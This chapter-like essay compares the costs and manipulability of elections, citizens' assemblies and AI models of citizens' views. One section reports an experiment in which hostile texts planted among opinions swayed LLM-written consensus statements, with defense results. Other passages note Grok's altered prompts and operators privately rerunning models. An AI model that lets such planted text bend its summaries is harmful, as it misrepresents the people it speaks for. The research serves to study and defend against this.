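When a user edits an opinion, the platform can't tell whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. If the agent was wrong, its earlier statements should be corrected too, whereas a change of mind should affect only later ones. On Habermolt, a correction usually updated the agent's memory, but the platform couldn't apply it to similar discussions the agent had already joined. Users would have to find and fix those one by one, and users with the busiest agents would have the most to fix.

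Low and Duys, two of the site's creators, have since said that they designed revision as an afterthought and came to see it as the most important part. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), they explain that nobody bothers to check an agent when the result won't change anything. Real votes would give people more reason to check, though Downs's problem suggests that many still wouldn't. Low and Duys also accept that predicting what somebody would prefer does not amount to a mandate to act for them.

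### What a working right to object would look like

Eight of the 91 users made corrections. They may be nearly everyone the agents misrepresented, if there were about 10 such people, or only a small share, if there were 80. Nobody can tell which, because the researchers didn't measure how often the agents were wrong.

The share of an agent's errors that users catch is a much better measure of whether correction works than the number of edits. An operator could estimate this share by asking a random sample of users for their views before showing them what the agent said. Suppose two systems each record 1,000 opinions, and users correct 10 real errors in each. If the sample suggests that 20 opinions were wrong in one system and 200 in the other, users caught half of the errors in the first and 5 percent in the second.

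How large that share must be depends on how close the vote is. If *E* errors favor the winning side and the winner leads by *L* votes, users can reverse the result only if they correct a share *c* of the errors such that

*c* > *L* / (2*E*)

The 2 is there because each correction takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In Rosa's city, more than half of the errors would have to be corrected to change the result, as stated earlier. If the 20,000 errors had left the winner with a lead of 4,000, correcting more than 10 percent of them would have been enough. About 9 percent of Habermolt's users ever revised an opinion. If the same share of errors were corrected, the wrong side would still win in both cases.

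The corrections also need checking. Some should reverse votes, because if people only adjust the wording, they may not be seeing the system's serious mistakes. Users should mark whether each correction fixes an error or reflects a change of mind. People with little education or free time should catch about as large a share of their agents' errors as everyone else. When someone has heard the model's argument and still disagrees, the system should always record that person's answer, because even one exception brings back predictions that nobody can challenge.

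In a stricter test, the operator would show some users a deliberately reversed vote that won't be counted, and tell them afterward. If most of them approved it, as the Swedish experiment suggests they might, their approval of real votes would be weak evidence that those votes matched their views. The operator would do better to ask people directly, at least on the decisions that matter most to them, and use the prediction only when they don't answer.

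## What each method costs in money and time

Asking people what they think is the most reliable way to check an AI representative, but it takes up the time that modeling is supposed to save. A comparison of the methods therefore has to include public money, citizens' hours, and what is spent on checking the result. It helps to list these separately, because a method that costs the government very little may take up millions of hours of citizens' time.

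### Elections and parliaments

The UK general election of December 2019 cost £147.4 million in public money, or £4.55 per vote, according to the UK Government's *Costs of the 2019 UK Parliamentary General Election* (2025). The total covers polling stations, postal votes, the count and the delivery of candidates' leaflets, but not the voter register or campaign spending.

Canada's 2025 election cost about C$570 million and took 230,000 people to run, according to Global News' *Elections Canada*. Elections Canada (2025) counted 19.8 million voters, so the election cost about C$29 per vote. Part of the gap in cost between countries comes from what each one includes in its total. Canada's 2021 total, for example, included at least C$70 million in reimbursements to parties and candidates.

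If voting took each of the 32.3 million British voters half an hour, they spent 16 million hours on it, not counting any time spent studying the choices. Their votes chose a government to handle every subject for several years. The count is easy to check, since candidates can send people to watch it and officials can recount the ballots. Checking how the winners govern is much more work, and parties and journalists do most of it at their own expense.

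A parliament costs far more than an election. France's 2026 budget bill provides €607.6 million for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, and €353.5 million for the Senate, according to an Assemblée budget summary. The total of €961 million is slightly more than €1 million for each of the 925 members.

Replacing a parliament with a lottery might not save much money. Guerrero's 20 legislatures would have 9,000 members in total, so paying each member $100,000 a year would cost $900 million annually, not counting staff, buildings or experts. Assemblies look cheap mainly because they usually meet for a few months and study one subject.

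### What citizens' assemblies have cost

The per-member figures below are totals divided by the number of members.

| Assembly | Members | Total cost | Cost per member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French climate convention | 150 | €5.97 million | €39,800 |
| French end-of-life convention | 185 | €4.7 million | €25,400 |
| Irish assembly of 2016–2018 | 100 | €2.05 million | €20,500 |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | 99 | €1.50 million | €15,200 |
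| Climate Assembly UK | 108 | £520,000 | £4,800 |

In 2023 the French government itemized the climate convention's costs in *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a reply to a question from the member of parliament Sitzenstuhl. Facilitators, who ran the discussions, cost €2.09 million, more than four times as much as the members' allowances. Members received €86.04 a day, the rate for jurors, plus €10.03 for each working hour they missed. Finding the 150 members by lottery cost €282,000, or about €1,900 per member. The list omits the regular salaries of the roughly 50 public employees who helped.

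Members of the Irish assemblies got their travel expenses back and some help with childcare, but were not paid for attending or for missing work, according to the Oireachtas (2019), the Irish parliament. This is partly why the Irish assemblies look cheaper. The yearly figures that the government gave parliament in 2019 add up to €2.36 million for the 2016–2018 assembly, while the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025) gives €2.05 million. That assembly covered five topics, at an average of between €400,000 and €500,000 each.

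Climate Assembly UK, which met over six weekends, cost taxpayers even less than the table suggests. Its *Budget* lists £120,000 from the House of Commons and £200,000 from each of two charitable foundations, so public money paid for less than a quarter of it.

Senator Bilhac's *Rapport d'information* (2023) found that the end-of-life convention had cost well over the planned €3.05 million. One reason was the price of trains and hotels, since the national railway had paid 75 percent of members' fares for the climate convention but not for this one. Bilhac suggested holding five or six sessions instead of nine, with some work online. That would save money but leave members less time to study, which is the main thing an assembly's budget pays for.

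The most direct way to check an assembly's conclusion is to put the same question to a second randomly selected assembly, which roughly doubles the cost.

### Running a model of every adult

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In October 2025, Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens that its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 read and $5 per million it wrote. The two-hour interviews that Joon Sung Park and colleagues used to build their models produced transcripts of about 6,500 words, or nearly 9,000 tokens.

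If the model reads one person's transcript and a description of a bill, 10,000 tokens in total, and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it votes, it costs 1.5 cents. Modeling the votes of all 40 million adults in a country would cost $600,000 per bill, less than half the price of the Irish assembly on gender equality.

The saving shrinks if the models do more than vote. If they also read briefings and debated in groups, each might have to run ten times, and one decision would cost about $6 million, roughly as much as the French climate convention. A parliament that used the models for 1,000 simple votes a year, without briefings or debate, would pay $600 million, close to the National Assembly's whole budget. Cheaper models or bulk discounts could greatly reduce these costs, and a stronger model could make them several times higher.

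### Citizens' hours in a country of 40 million adults

Computing costs don't include the time people spend supplying the data. The table compares three ways of deciding one question and counts each day of an assembly as eight hours.

| Method | Hours before the first decision | Hours for each decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every adult reads about the question for one hour | 0 | 40,000,000 |
| 150 members meet for seven two-day weekends | 0 | 16,800 |
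| An AI interviews every adult for two hours and builds a model of each | 80,000,000 | 0, if nobody checks |

The interviews take as much time as about 4,760 assemblies like the one in the table. Real assemblies can take longer. *Les temps de l'enfant* (Charbonnier, 2025) reports that the 133 members of a French convention on children's schedules deliberated for 21 days, which comes to about 22,300 hours in total. The interviews would still take as long as 3,580 such conventions.

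Modeling becomes cheaper in citizens' time only if enough decisions share the interviews. The break-even number is

*n* = *N* × *h* / (*A* − *c*)

where *N* is the number of adults, *h* the length of each interview in hours, *A* the hours that citizens spend on each decision under the other method, and *c* the hours they spend on each decision checking their models.

If nobody checks anything, *c* is zero. In that case, the interviews break even with an hour of reading by everyone after two decisions, and with assemblies after about 4,760. At the US Congress's recent pace of roughly 150 laws a year, 4,760 decisions would take 32 years, and most of the people interviewed would have changed their minds about something by then.

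If every adult spent one minute checking each predicted vote, the checking would take 667,000 hours per decision, as much time as 40 assemblies. *A* − *c* would be negative, so modeling would take more time than assemblies however many decisions it covered. For modeling to take less, checking would have to stay under about 1.5 seconds per person per decision. Even with five-minute checks, though, modeling would take less time than having every adult read for an hour about each decision.

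The same calculation works for money. If the government paid people at the French daily rate, two hours of interviews would come to about €21.50 each, or €860 million in total. Treating a euro and a dollar as equal, and using the $600,000 figure for a vote, modeling would become cheaper than conventions like the French climate one after about 160 decisions. It would take about 950 decisions to become cheaper than assemblies like the Irish one on gender equality. If people weren't paid, modeling would save public money from the first decision, but only because they gave their time for free.

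Defenders of modeling can argue that hours per person matter more than total hours. A two-hour interview takes less time than the average American spends watching television in a day, while an assembly takes 112 hours from each member. The interviews also spread the burden over everyone and give everyone a say. This argument is reasonable, but making it means giving up the claim that modeling saves citizens time overall.

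The government could also interview only 1,000 randomly chosen adults, which would take 2,000 hours, far less than one assembly. Models built from these interviews might help show what the public as a whole is likely to think, but nobody outside the sample would have a representative. They would serve as a cheaper opinion poll with less direct evidence. The government could instead use existing data, such as people's purchases and posts, which takes almost no time but gives people much less control over what information the model uses.

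### Updating, privacy and checking

These estimates assume that each person is interviewed only once. A country with 40 million adults might have 600,000 people turning 18 each year, and interviewing them would take 1.2 million hours, as many as 71 assemblies take. Interviewing everyone again every four years would average 20 million hours a year, so the country would have to replace almost 1,200 assemblies every year to break even.

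Updating models less often saves time but makes them less accurate. People who have just lost a job, had a child or left a church are probably more likely to have changed their minds, so their models would tend to be more out of date.

The loss of privacy is harder to price. A secret ballot prevents anyone from finding out how Rosa voted, but anyone who got hold of her model could ask it how she would vote on any question, including ones she has never thought about. If her two hours of conversation about her beliefs leaked, she couldn't replace them as she could a stolen bank card. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that all the transcripts leak, and the average person would pay €50 to prevent a leak. For 40 million people, the expected loss is €20 million a year. The 1 percent and the €50 are invented, but a real budget would probably leave this cost out.

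The government also has to pay for real deliberations to test the predictions. An estimate within 5 percentage points requires about 384 people if their answers are independent, and about 615 if they talk in groups of 13 and influence each other slightly, as in the earlier example.

A weekend with 615 people takes 9,840 hours of participants' time and costs about €3.5 million, assuming each person costs a seventh of what the French climate convention cost per member. Checking whether the models are equally accurate for four groups, such as people with different levels of education, requires 615 people from each group. That raises the total to about €14 million and 39,360 hours, more than twice the time a whole assembly takes.

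The government wouldn't need to do this for every decision. If it checked one in twenty, the checks would average about €700,000 and 2,000 hours per decision, more than doubling the price of the simple $600,000 vote. But checking one question gives limited assurance about the other nineteen, since models that predict views on taxes well may do badly on nuclear power. When the government does check a question, it learns what informed citizens think and no longer needs the prediction.

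### When a low price is a danger

If the public is split 55–45, an official who wants the minority's answer would need about nine random samples of 150 people, on average, to get it. Twenty samples would give a 90 percent chance of getting it at least once. Nine conventions like France's climate convention would cost about €54 million and take years, with the press following them. Nine runs with AI models of 150 random citizens would cost about $20, at $2.25 each, and could be finished in a morning.

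Modeling every adult removes the chance differences between samples, but the official could still get a preferred result by switching to another model, rewording the question or changing what the simulated citizens learn. The six models in the Shin-Kori simulation started so far apart that someone who tried them all could have reported almost any result.

Repetition is a problem when the runs are private, the answers vary, and someone who cares about the result chooses which one to publish. Otherwise, cheap repetition is useful. An operator who ran 20 separate samples of 150 and published the combined result would have a sample of 3,000, which would cut the margin of error for an evenly split public from 8 points to under 2.

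An expensive process is harder to repeat in secret until it gives the answer its organiser wants. The Irish government could ask voters about the Nice and Lisbon treaties a second time, but it couldn't do so unnoticed. A cheap process, such as querying AI models of citizens, needs rules against secret repetition. The operator could announce the question, the model and the number of runs in advance, then publish every result. However, it could still rehearse in private and announce only the setup that gave the answer it wanted. To prevent this, an independent body would have to choose the setup after the operator had submitted the question, and run it on computers that the operator doesn't control.

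## How whoever designs the process can steer it

A designer can steer a decision by testing setups in private until one gives the answer they want. Most other ways look more ordinary, such as moving a boundary, choosing an expert or leaving a topic out of a briefing. The table lists the main points where a designer can influence the result.

| Method | Steering point | Who usually controls it | Could an outsider detect steering? |
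| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | District lines | Legislature or a commission | Yes, by comparing the map with computer-drawn ones |
| Elections | Ballot access | Legislature and election officials | Usually, because excluded candidates complain |
| Elections | Campaign money | Donors, within limits that lawmakers set | Partly, because some donors stay anonymous |
| Lotteries | The question | The government that commissions the assembly | Yes, though omissions are easy to miss |
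| Lotteries | Experts | Organizing committee | Names are public, reasons for choosing them often aren't |
| Lotteries | Briefing papers | Organizers' staff | Yes, if they publish them |
| Lotteries | Facilitators | A hired firm | Rarely, because small groups talk in private |
| Lotteries | Quotas | Organizers | Yes |
| AI | Choice of model | The operator | Only if it names the exact version |
| AI | Data about people | The operator and its suppliers | Rarely, because the data are private |
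| AI | Definition of "better informed" | The operator | Only if it publishes the definition |
| AI | Combination rule | The operator | Yes, if it publishes the rule and the predictions |

### District lines, ballots and money

In most US states, the legislature draws the districts for the House of Representatives. A party that controls the map can pack its opponents into a few districts, which they win by huge margins, and spread the rest thinly so that they lose narrowly everywhere else.

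North Carolina shows how much a district map can affect results. In 2022, under a map imposed by judges, each party won seven of the state's U.S. House seats. The Republican legislature then drew a new map, and in 2024 Republicans won 10 of the 14 seats, with a little over half the vote in both years. The new map probably accounts for most of the three-seat gain, since three Democratic incumbents did not run for re-election after seeing their new districts.

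Outsiders can detect this kind of steering. Under an earlier map, Republicans won 10 of 13 seats in 2016 with about 53 percent of the vote. For a lawsuit, the political scientist Jowei Chen had a computer draw 3,000 maps that followed ordinary rules, such as keeping districts compact and equal in population. All of them would have given Democrats at least one more seat than they won. David Lewis, a legislator in charge of the map, had openly said that he wanted a 10–3 split because he didn't think 11–2 was possible. Even so, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't strike down a map for favoring a party.

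Restrictions on who may run are also easy to see. In 2024, Iran's Guardian Council approved only 6 of the 80 people who registered to run for president. Money is harder to trace. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, estimated that groups that hide their donors put about $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal elections. Voters couldn't find out who paid for these groups' advertisements, which makes the advertisements poor cues.

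In an election, the losing party has a strong reason to look for steering and enough money to hire someone like Chen. Random selection and AI models of citizens' views lack this safeguard unless someone builds it in.

### The French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is one of the best-documented examples of how organizers and a government can shape an assembly's work. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) draws on the notes, surveys and recordings of 30 social scientists who followed it from inside.

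President Macron promised in April 2019 to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", and in return he wanted proposals ready to become law. Carnegie Endowment (2020) argues that this promise gave the convention political power from the start, unlike Climate Assembly UK, which existed to inform parliament.

The prime minister set the question of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", so the target was already settled. He had the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official advisory body, organize the convention, and he chose two people from think tanks to chair the committee that would run it. The chairs appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, and two seats rotated among the citizens. Lawyers and technical experts helped the citizens draft their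 proposals, and three guarantors monitored the fairness of the process.

The committee then made several choices that affected the result.

- It divided the citizens into groups on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. All five deal mainly with how people use energy, so the convention hardly discussed how France produces it, including the future of nuclear power.
- It invited the experts without always explaining why, and didn't consistently separate scientists from campaigners. Citizens asked for particular speakers and sometimes got no response. Experts who disagreed usually took turns speaking and couldn't challenge each other's evidence.
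- It had the citizens vote on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each, and told them the voting rules only a few hours beforehand. Someone who liked twelve measures and hated the thirteenth had to accept or reject them all, which is the bundling problem of elections on a smaller scale.

Every block passed except one, a proposal to cut the working week to 28 hours. Nearly all the others got at least 85 percent of the vote, although each citizen had helped draft only about a fifth of the measures. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting by block raised these figures, but that the trust citizens had built up in each other's work did too.

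Macron accepted 146 of the 149 measures. He rejected a 4 percent tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government then rewrote many of the others as a bill, which parliament passed in July 2021. A referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because it didn't get the parliamentary support it needed.

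Counts of what France enacted differ. LSE's *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* found that the government had implemented 20 percent of the recommendations as written and another 51 percent in modified form. The consulting firm Carbone 4 counted 18 measures adopted unchanged, or 12 percent, 26 not adopted, and the other 105 only partly adopted. The two counts seem to define "unchanged" differently, but in both, the government adopted most measures in altered form. According to LSE, the government favored incentives over regulation.

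In February 2021, while the bill was before parliament, the citizens met again and gave the government's follow-up an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 valid votes were zeros, probably in protest. The citizens still gave 7.6 out of 10 when asked how much citizens' assemblies could improve democracy.

The government's power to pick and rewrite finished proposals probably changed the outcome more than anything the organizers did. Its effect was also easier to see, because the convention had published its proposals and anyone could compare them with the law.

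### How much organizers shape what citizens recommend

Giraudet and colleagues concluded that the organizers had a significant influence but left the citizens free to make their own choices. Their best evidence is that the citizens sometimes went against the organizers. Members of the organizing bodies encouraged the citizens to send their proposals to a referendum, but 60 to 80 percent voted against this for the technical measures. The citizens also proposed making "ecocide", or severe environmental destruction, a crime, which went beyond what the prime minister had asked for. In a survey at the last working session, 27 of 63 citizens said outside experts had proposed measures the citizens hadn't thought of, and only 7 said this of the organizing committee.

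When asked where they got the information behind their opinions, 92 percent of citizens named the outside experts among their most important sources. The experts therefore probably influenced citizens more than the committee did, but the committee had chosen the experts.

Citizens can also steer each other. At the convention's first session, 72 of 136 citizens surveyed supported raising France's carbon tax, and the committee had planned to discuss it. During a debate with economists at the second session, a few citizens angrily interrupted, saying they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. The convention never returned to the subject. At the end, 57 percent favored waiting five years before discussing any increase.

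One reason for caution about the favorable verdict is that one of the paper's 30 authors, Jean-Michel Fourniau, also sat on the organizing committee. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier account by the same research group, put more weight on the organizers' push for consensus, which it said left "little room for expressing dissent". Even 30 researchers couldn't follow every small-group discussion, and the organizers didn't record most of them, so the facilitators' influence is the hardest to judge.

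Observing an assembly also can't show what the citizens would have proposed with other experts or another list of topics. If the committee had included a group on electricity, the citizens might have made a recommendation on nuclear power. Finding out would take at least two assemblies on the same question with different organizers.

The choice of quotas can also affect the result. Climate Assembly UK chose members partly by their attitudes to climate change so that the mix would match the public's. The French convention didn't, and its members turned out to be more concerned about the environment than the public. Either choice is defensible, but an organizer who knew in advance which way the volunteers leaned could steer the result by choosing whether to use such a quota.

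### One supplier for every representative

Whoever runs a system of AI representatives makes similar choices, but a small team could change any of them in an afternoon. The choice of model alone can be decisive, since initial support for building the reactors ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the six models in the Shin-Kori simulation. The data can also tilt the result. If Rosa's city built its models from shopping records, for example, the models would reflect what people buy more than what they think is fair.

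An operator can also steer the combination step. As *Habermolt* describes, some systems write a single statement for the whole group, while the website Pol.is shows where clusters of people disagree. An operator who wants a decision to look uncontroversial would prefer a single statement. Simulated discussion can also exaggerate agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI models reached full agreement more often than the human groups they were imitating.

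Errors do much more damage when every representative comes from the same supplier. Suppose Rosa's city has 500,000 adults who are evenly split on the daily charge, and the models misread 10 percent of them. If the errors are independent and equally likely on both sides, they nearly cancel, and the charge wins or loses by a few hundred votes. Now suppose all the models come from one company and misread 11 percent of opponents but 9 percent of supporters. The overall error rate is still 10 percent, but the charge wins by 10,000 votes.

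Using several suppliers helps if their tilts differ. If one supplier's tilt typically creates a false lead of *T* votes, *k* suppliers with equal shares of the population typically create a lead of about

*T* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the suppliers' tilts. With ten suppliers whose tilts are unrelated, the false lead falls from 10,000 votes to about 3,200. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 7,400, and adding more suppliers could never bring it below about 7,100. Since the companies train their models on much of the same text, the higher correlation is more realistic.

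There is some evidence that AI models represent the views of people on one side of politics better than those of people on the other. In the same thesis as his Brazilian experiment, Gudiño-Rosero built AI models of 138 Swiss members of parliament from their voting records and speeches. Each model rated how well press releases from the member's party represented the member, and he compared this with a rating based on the member's own later speeches. The ratings had a correlation of 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. He suggests that conservatives may hold a wider range of positions or state their demands less directly, and he can't rule out bias in the model's training. A language model also produced the speech-based ratings, so some of the gap could come from how it interpreted the speeches.

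A supplier could also introduce a bias on purpose by changing the instructions it gives its model. Every representative in the country could then lean the same way the next morning, even though no citizen had changed their mind.

### Hostile text and AI-written consensus

Participants can also steer the result by submitting opinions written to manipulate the AI model instead of to persuade other people. Gudiño-Rosero tested this with data from the British experiment in which an AI mediator wrote statements for small groups. He replaced one person's opinion with a hostile text, had seven fairly small language models write consensus statements, and checked whether the statements' position on the policy had changed.

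The models were easiest to manipulate when opinion was finely balanced, which is when people most need a fair summary. Hostile texts in favor of a policy turned 79 percent of the undecided statements into support, compared with 58 percent of the statements that had opposed it. In nearly every model, the attacks worked better for positions in the programs of right-wing parties that support the United Kingdom than for those of left-wing parties that favor independence or a united Ireland.

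He then added three defenses to one of the models.

| Defense | Share of statements that changed position |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes hostile texts | 47.7% |
| Filter, plus reducing each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training the model to count positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The filter caught more than 99 percent of the hostile texts and deleted no genuine opinions, but nearly half the statements still changed. Most of the remaining errors probably occurred because the model has difficulty counting opinions, which would explain why the training helped so much. Even without an attack, the full set of defenses changed about 15 percent of statements. The attacks were simple, and Gudiño-Rosero warns that once a filter is public, attackers can practice against it.

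The damage a hostile text can do depends on how the system combines views. If a separate model reads each person's data and the city counts the votes, a hostile text should affect only its writer's vote. If one model reads everyone's opinions and writes a summary, the same text can affect the result for everybody. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* recommends using AI to find agreement among positions that people wrote themselves, not to write the consensus for them. The paper's main concern is that AI might replace human reasoning, but its advice would also make attacks less effective, because a hostile text would be just one more statement that other people could reject.

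### Whether extrapolation keeps the builders' values out

Yudkowsky hoped that coherent extrapolated volition would keep the builders of a very powerful AI from casting "a vote larger than anyone else".

His thought experiment about terrorists gives this idea some support. Suppose one possible builder is a devout Muslim and another is an atheist. Each would reject the other's list of values, but both might accept the same method of extrapolation, because each expects that people who knew more would come to agree with him. They can't both be right, but neither can rig the method if he doesn't know what result it will produce.

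This agreement depends on the two builders not knowing the result. Suppose they could easily forecast that people would become more religious after ten years of reflection but less religious after a hundred. They would then fight over the number of years, because whoever set it would decide the result, and neither number is more neutral than the other.

The main objection to Yudkowsky's claim is that deciding which conditions are better is a value choice, even if the builder can't predict the outcome. His design contains at least two such choices.

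- It looks for wishes that humanity shares instead of granting each person their own wishes. His reason is that humanity could later choose the individual version, but couldn't go back the other way. He admits that if libertarians are right that nobody may coerce anyone else, his design is wrong.
- It starts with the people alive today and lets them decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. Someone who thinks animals should count equally would say that this has already decided the question against them.

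Yudkowsky replies that the starting method is only temporary, because the AI would use it to work out what method people would prefer, then switch to that one. If every reasonable starting method led to the same final one, it wouldn't matter which of them the builders chose. But he accepts that different starting methods might lead to different final ones, each looking best by its own standard. He says he would be content as long as the world ended up a "Nice Place to Live", but someone still has to judge what counts as nice.

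He also admits that letting humanity decide "is still a decision", and tries to limit how much power that decision gives the builders. They could switch the system off and try another method, but he allows about three tries in all, and calls searching through many methods for a favorable one "gerrymandering". If each method had an independent 10 percent chance of giving the builders the result they want, their chance of getting it at least once would be 27 percent with three tries and 81 percent with sixteen.

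Despite the limit, builders can forecast the results of a hundred methods and officially try only the one they like best. Extrapolation therefore gives them less control than writing a list of values would, but only as long as they can't predict its conclusions. Even then, they have more influence than everybody else. The protection is weakest in ordinary politics, where results are easy to forecast. Rosa's city could test twenty versions of "better informed" on its models, choose the one whose results it liked, and claim to have adopted it on principle.

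### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public random draw | Choosing favorable members | The question, quotas and experts |
| Opposing parties choose the experts | One-sided information | Positions that no party holds |
| Published prompts | Hidden instructions to a model | The model's own bias |
| Several independent models | One supplier's tilt | Errors that all the models share |
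| Outside replication | Selective reporting of results | Bias in the published setup |

A public random draw is the easiest of these safeguards to check. In the method that de Azevedo and Gölz developed, the quotas determine each panel's chance of selection, so the organizers have no other choices to make. De Azevedo and Gölz also show how to run the draw as a physical lottery that people can watch. For example, organizers could number 1,000 possible panels and draw three balls in front of cameras to choose one. Nobody can predict who will win a seat, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance.

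Letting opposing parties choose the experts deals with the strongest influence on the French citizens. Each side would name half the speakers and could question the other half. The operator of an AI system could similarly run the models twice, once with a briefing from each side. If both runs gave the same answer, one-sided information probably didn't decide it. If the answers differed, the operator would have to publish both. Letting the parties choose works badly when they share an interest, as sitting politicians do on campaign finance, so the organizers should reserve some places for experts chosen by other groups.

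Publishing prompts helps people find out what went wrong, but usually only after it has happened. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt and started publishing its prompts. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in several posts. Anyone could then find a new line in the published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but the posts had already appeared. Publishing prompts can also help attackers, as it does with filters.

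Using several independent models would limit the damage from a change like this, because it would affect only one supplier's share of the representatives. Gudiño-Rosero recommends open-source models under state control, because the data that shape a model may be biased or out of date. Open models are easier to inspect and preserve, but state control would let the government choose the model, and the government often has the most to gain from steering the result.

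Repeating an AI run costs an outside team much less than repeating an assembly. The team could repeat the run exactly if it had the same model, prompts and data. However, the operator can't publish millions of private interviews, and a supplier may withdraw a model within a year or two. The operator would therefore have to keep a copy of the model and let accredited auditors, including some chosen by opposition parties, work with the data under supervision. Repeating an assembly requires new members and another organizer, and some of the difference between the two results would be due to chance.

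In assemblies, control of the experts is probably the most urgent power to share, because a public draw already protects the choice of members. Outside replication seems most valuable for AI, because auditors who rerun the system could also catch hidden prompts, selective reporting and a change of supplier.

### A trial of which method is hardest to steer

Researchers could measure steering by paying people to attempt it. On each of 50 policy questions, such as whether to approve a congestion charge, they would give two teams opposite goals and tell two other teams only to run a fair process. All four teams would make the choices that a real designer makes, and the teams with goals would earn a bonus for getting their answer without being caught.

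1. For assemblies, every team would run a weekend with its own random panel of 150 people. The Dallas weekend covered 47 proposals, so 50 questions should be manageable. At the price used earlier for a weekend of deliberation, the four panels would cost about €3.4 million.
2. For AI, every team would choose the model, the briefing and the combination rule, and would predict the views of the same public.
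3. For elections, every team would draw district lines for 50 past state elections, using the real votes, and see which party won a majority. This would leave out campaign money, which researchers can't ethically vary in a real election.

Auditors with access only to the public record would then guess what each team had wanted.

The measure of steering is

*S* = (share of cases in which the opposed teams got opposite results) − (share in which the two fair teams did)

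If the opposed teams got opposite answers on 20 of the 50 questions in the assemblies, and the fair teams did on 5, *S* would be 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. If the questions were independent, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so a trial of this size could detect large differences between methods but not small ones.

The auditors' success matters as much as *S*. A method with an *S* of 30 whose auditors identify a team's goal 95 percent of the time may be safer than one with an *S* of 15 whose auditors are right only half the time, the rate they would reach by guessing. This holds only if somebody has the power to act on what the auditors find. Auditors would have had little trouble identifying the goal behind North Carolina's maps, but the maps would still have gone into use.

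The researchers should run the trial twice, once with the safeguards and once without, to find out which ones reduce *S* and which only make the process look fair. Afterward, they would also have to tell the panel members that some of the organizers had tried to influence them. The results would probably still understate the danger, since a government would have years to prepare, a larger budget and much more to gain than a bonus.

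## Combining the methods, with fund investors' votes as an example

A trial that pays teams to steer assemblies, models and district maps would take years to arrange. But people have already proposed versions of all three methods for one real problem, how to cast the votes of those who own shares through investment funds.

Millions of people save for retirement in index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500 (about 500 large US companies). Each share usually carries a vote on who sits on the company's board, what its executives earn, and proposals from other shareholders. The fund manager casts these votes. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) estimate that Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together cast about 29 percent of the votes at the typical S&P 500 company.

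The three managers all voted the same way on only 31 percent of about a hundred environmental and social proposals between 2021 and 2023. Vanguard opposed 72 percent of the proposals and State Street 28 percent. The votes attached to a worker's savings can therefore depend on which firm the employer picked to run the pension plan.

*Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) points out that people buy index funds because they think nobody can reliably tell which companies will do well. Asking the funds' managers which rules would make a company do better is therefore odd. But investors have even less reason to study the proposals than voters have to study laws, because they own tiny stakes in 500 companies and have almost no chance of deciding a vote at any of them.

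### Choosing from a menu of policies

Vanguard has let some individual investors influence its votes since 2023. They choose one policy from a short list, such as always siding with the company's board, and the fund applies it to their portion of the shares, so they don't vote on each proposal. Much like voting for a party, this takes little attention, but investors have to accept the whole policy, and Vanguard writes the list. Hart and colleagues report that only 2 percent of the investors offered a choice made one, and 40 percent of those who did left the decision to Vanguard.

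Vanguard says investors have been able to enroll since March 2026 through ProxyVote.com, where many already vote the shares they own directly. In September, Vanguard (2026) reported a large increase in participation. The policy percentages in the table are weighted by the money invested.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors taking part | 82,000 | 507,000 |
| Money they had in the funds | $9 billion | $151 billion |
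| Average per participant | $110,000 | $298,000 |
| Chose to follow the company's board | 24% | 38% |
| Chose the fund's own policy | 35% | 28% |
| Chose a policy focused on financial returns | 23% | 22% |
| Chose an environmental and social policy | 18% | 12% |
| Chose to mirror other shareholders' votes | 1% | 1% |

According to Vanguard, about 22 million investors were eligible in February, so roughly 2.3 percent took part. That rate is hardly higher than in the pilot because the program also opened to many more people. The average holding nearly tripled, which suggests that large accounts drove much of the growth. Nearly 80 retirement plans covering more than a million workers also joined, but the plans' sponsors made the choice. Investors who chose a policy other than the fund's own held about $109 billion, less than 3 percent of the $4 trillion in the program.

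Fund managers may soon vote less. On December 2, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, said that passive funds may stop voting, abstain, copy how other shareholders vote or pass the decision to investors (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). Abstaining takes power from the manager without giving it to investors. If 29 percent of the votes were no longer cast, a shareholder who had cast 10 percent of the total would cast 14 percent of the rest.

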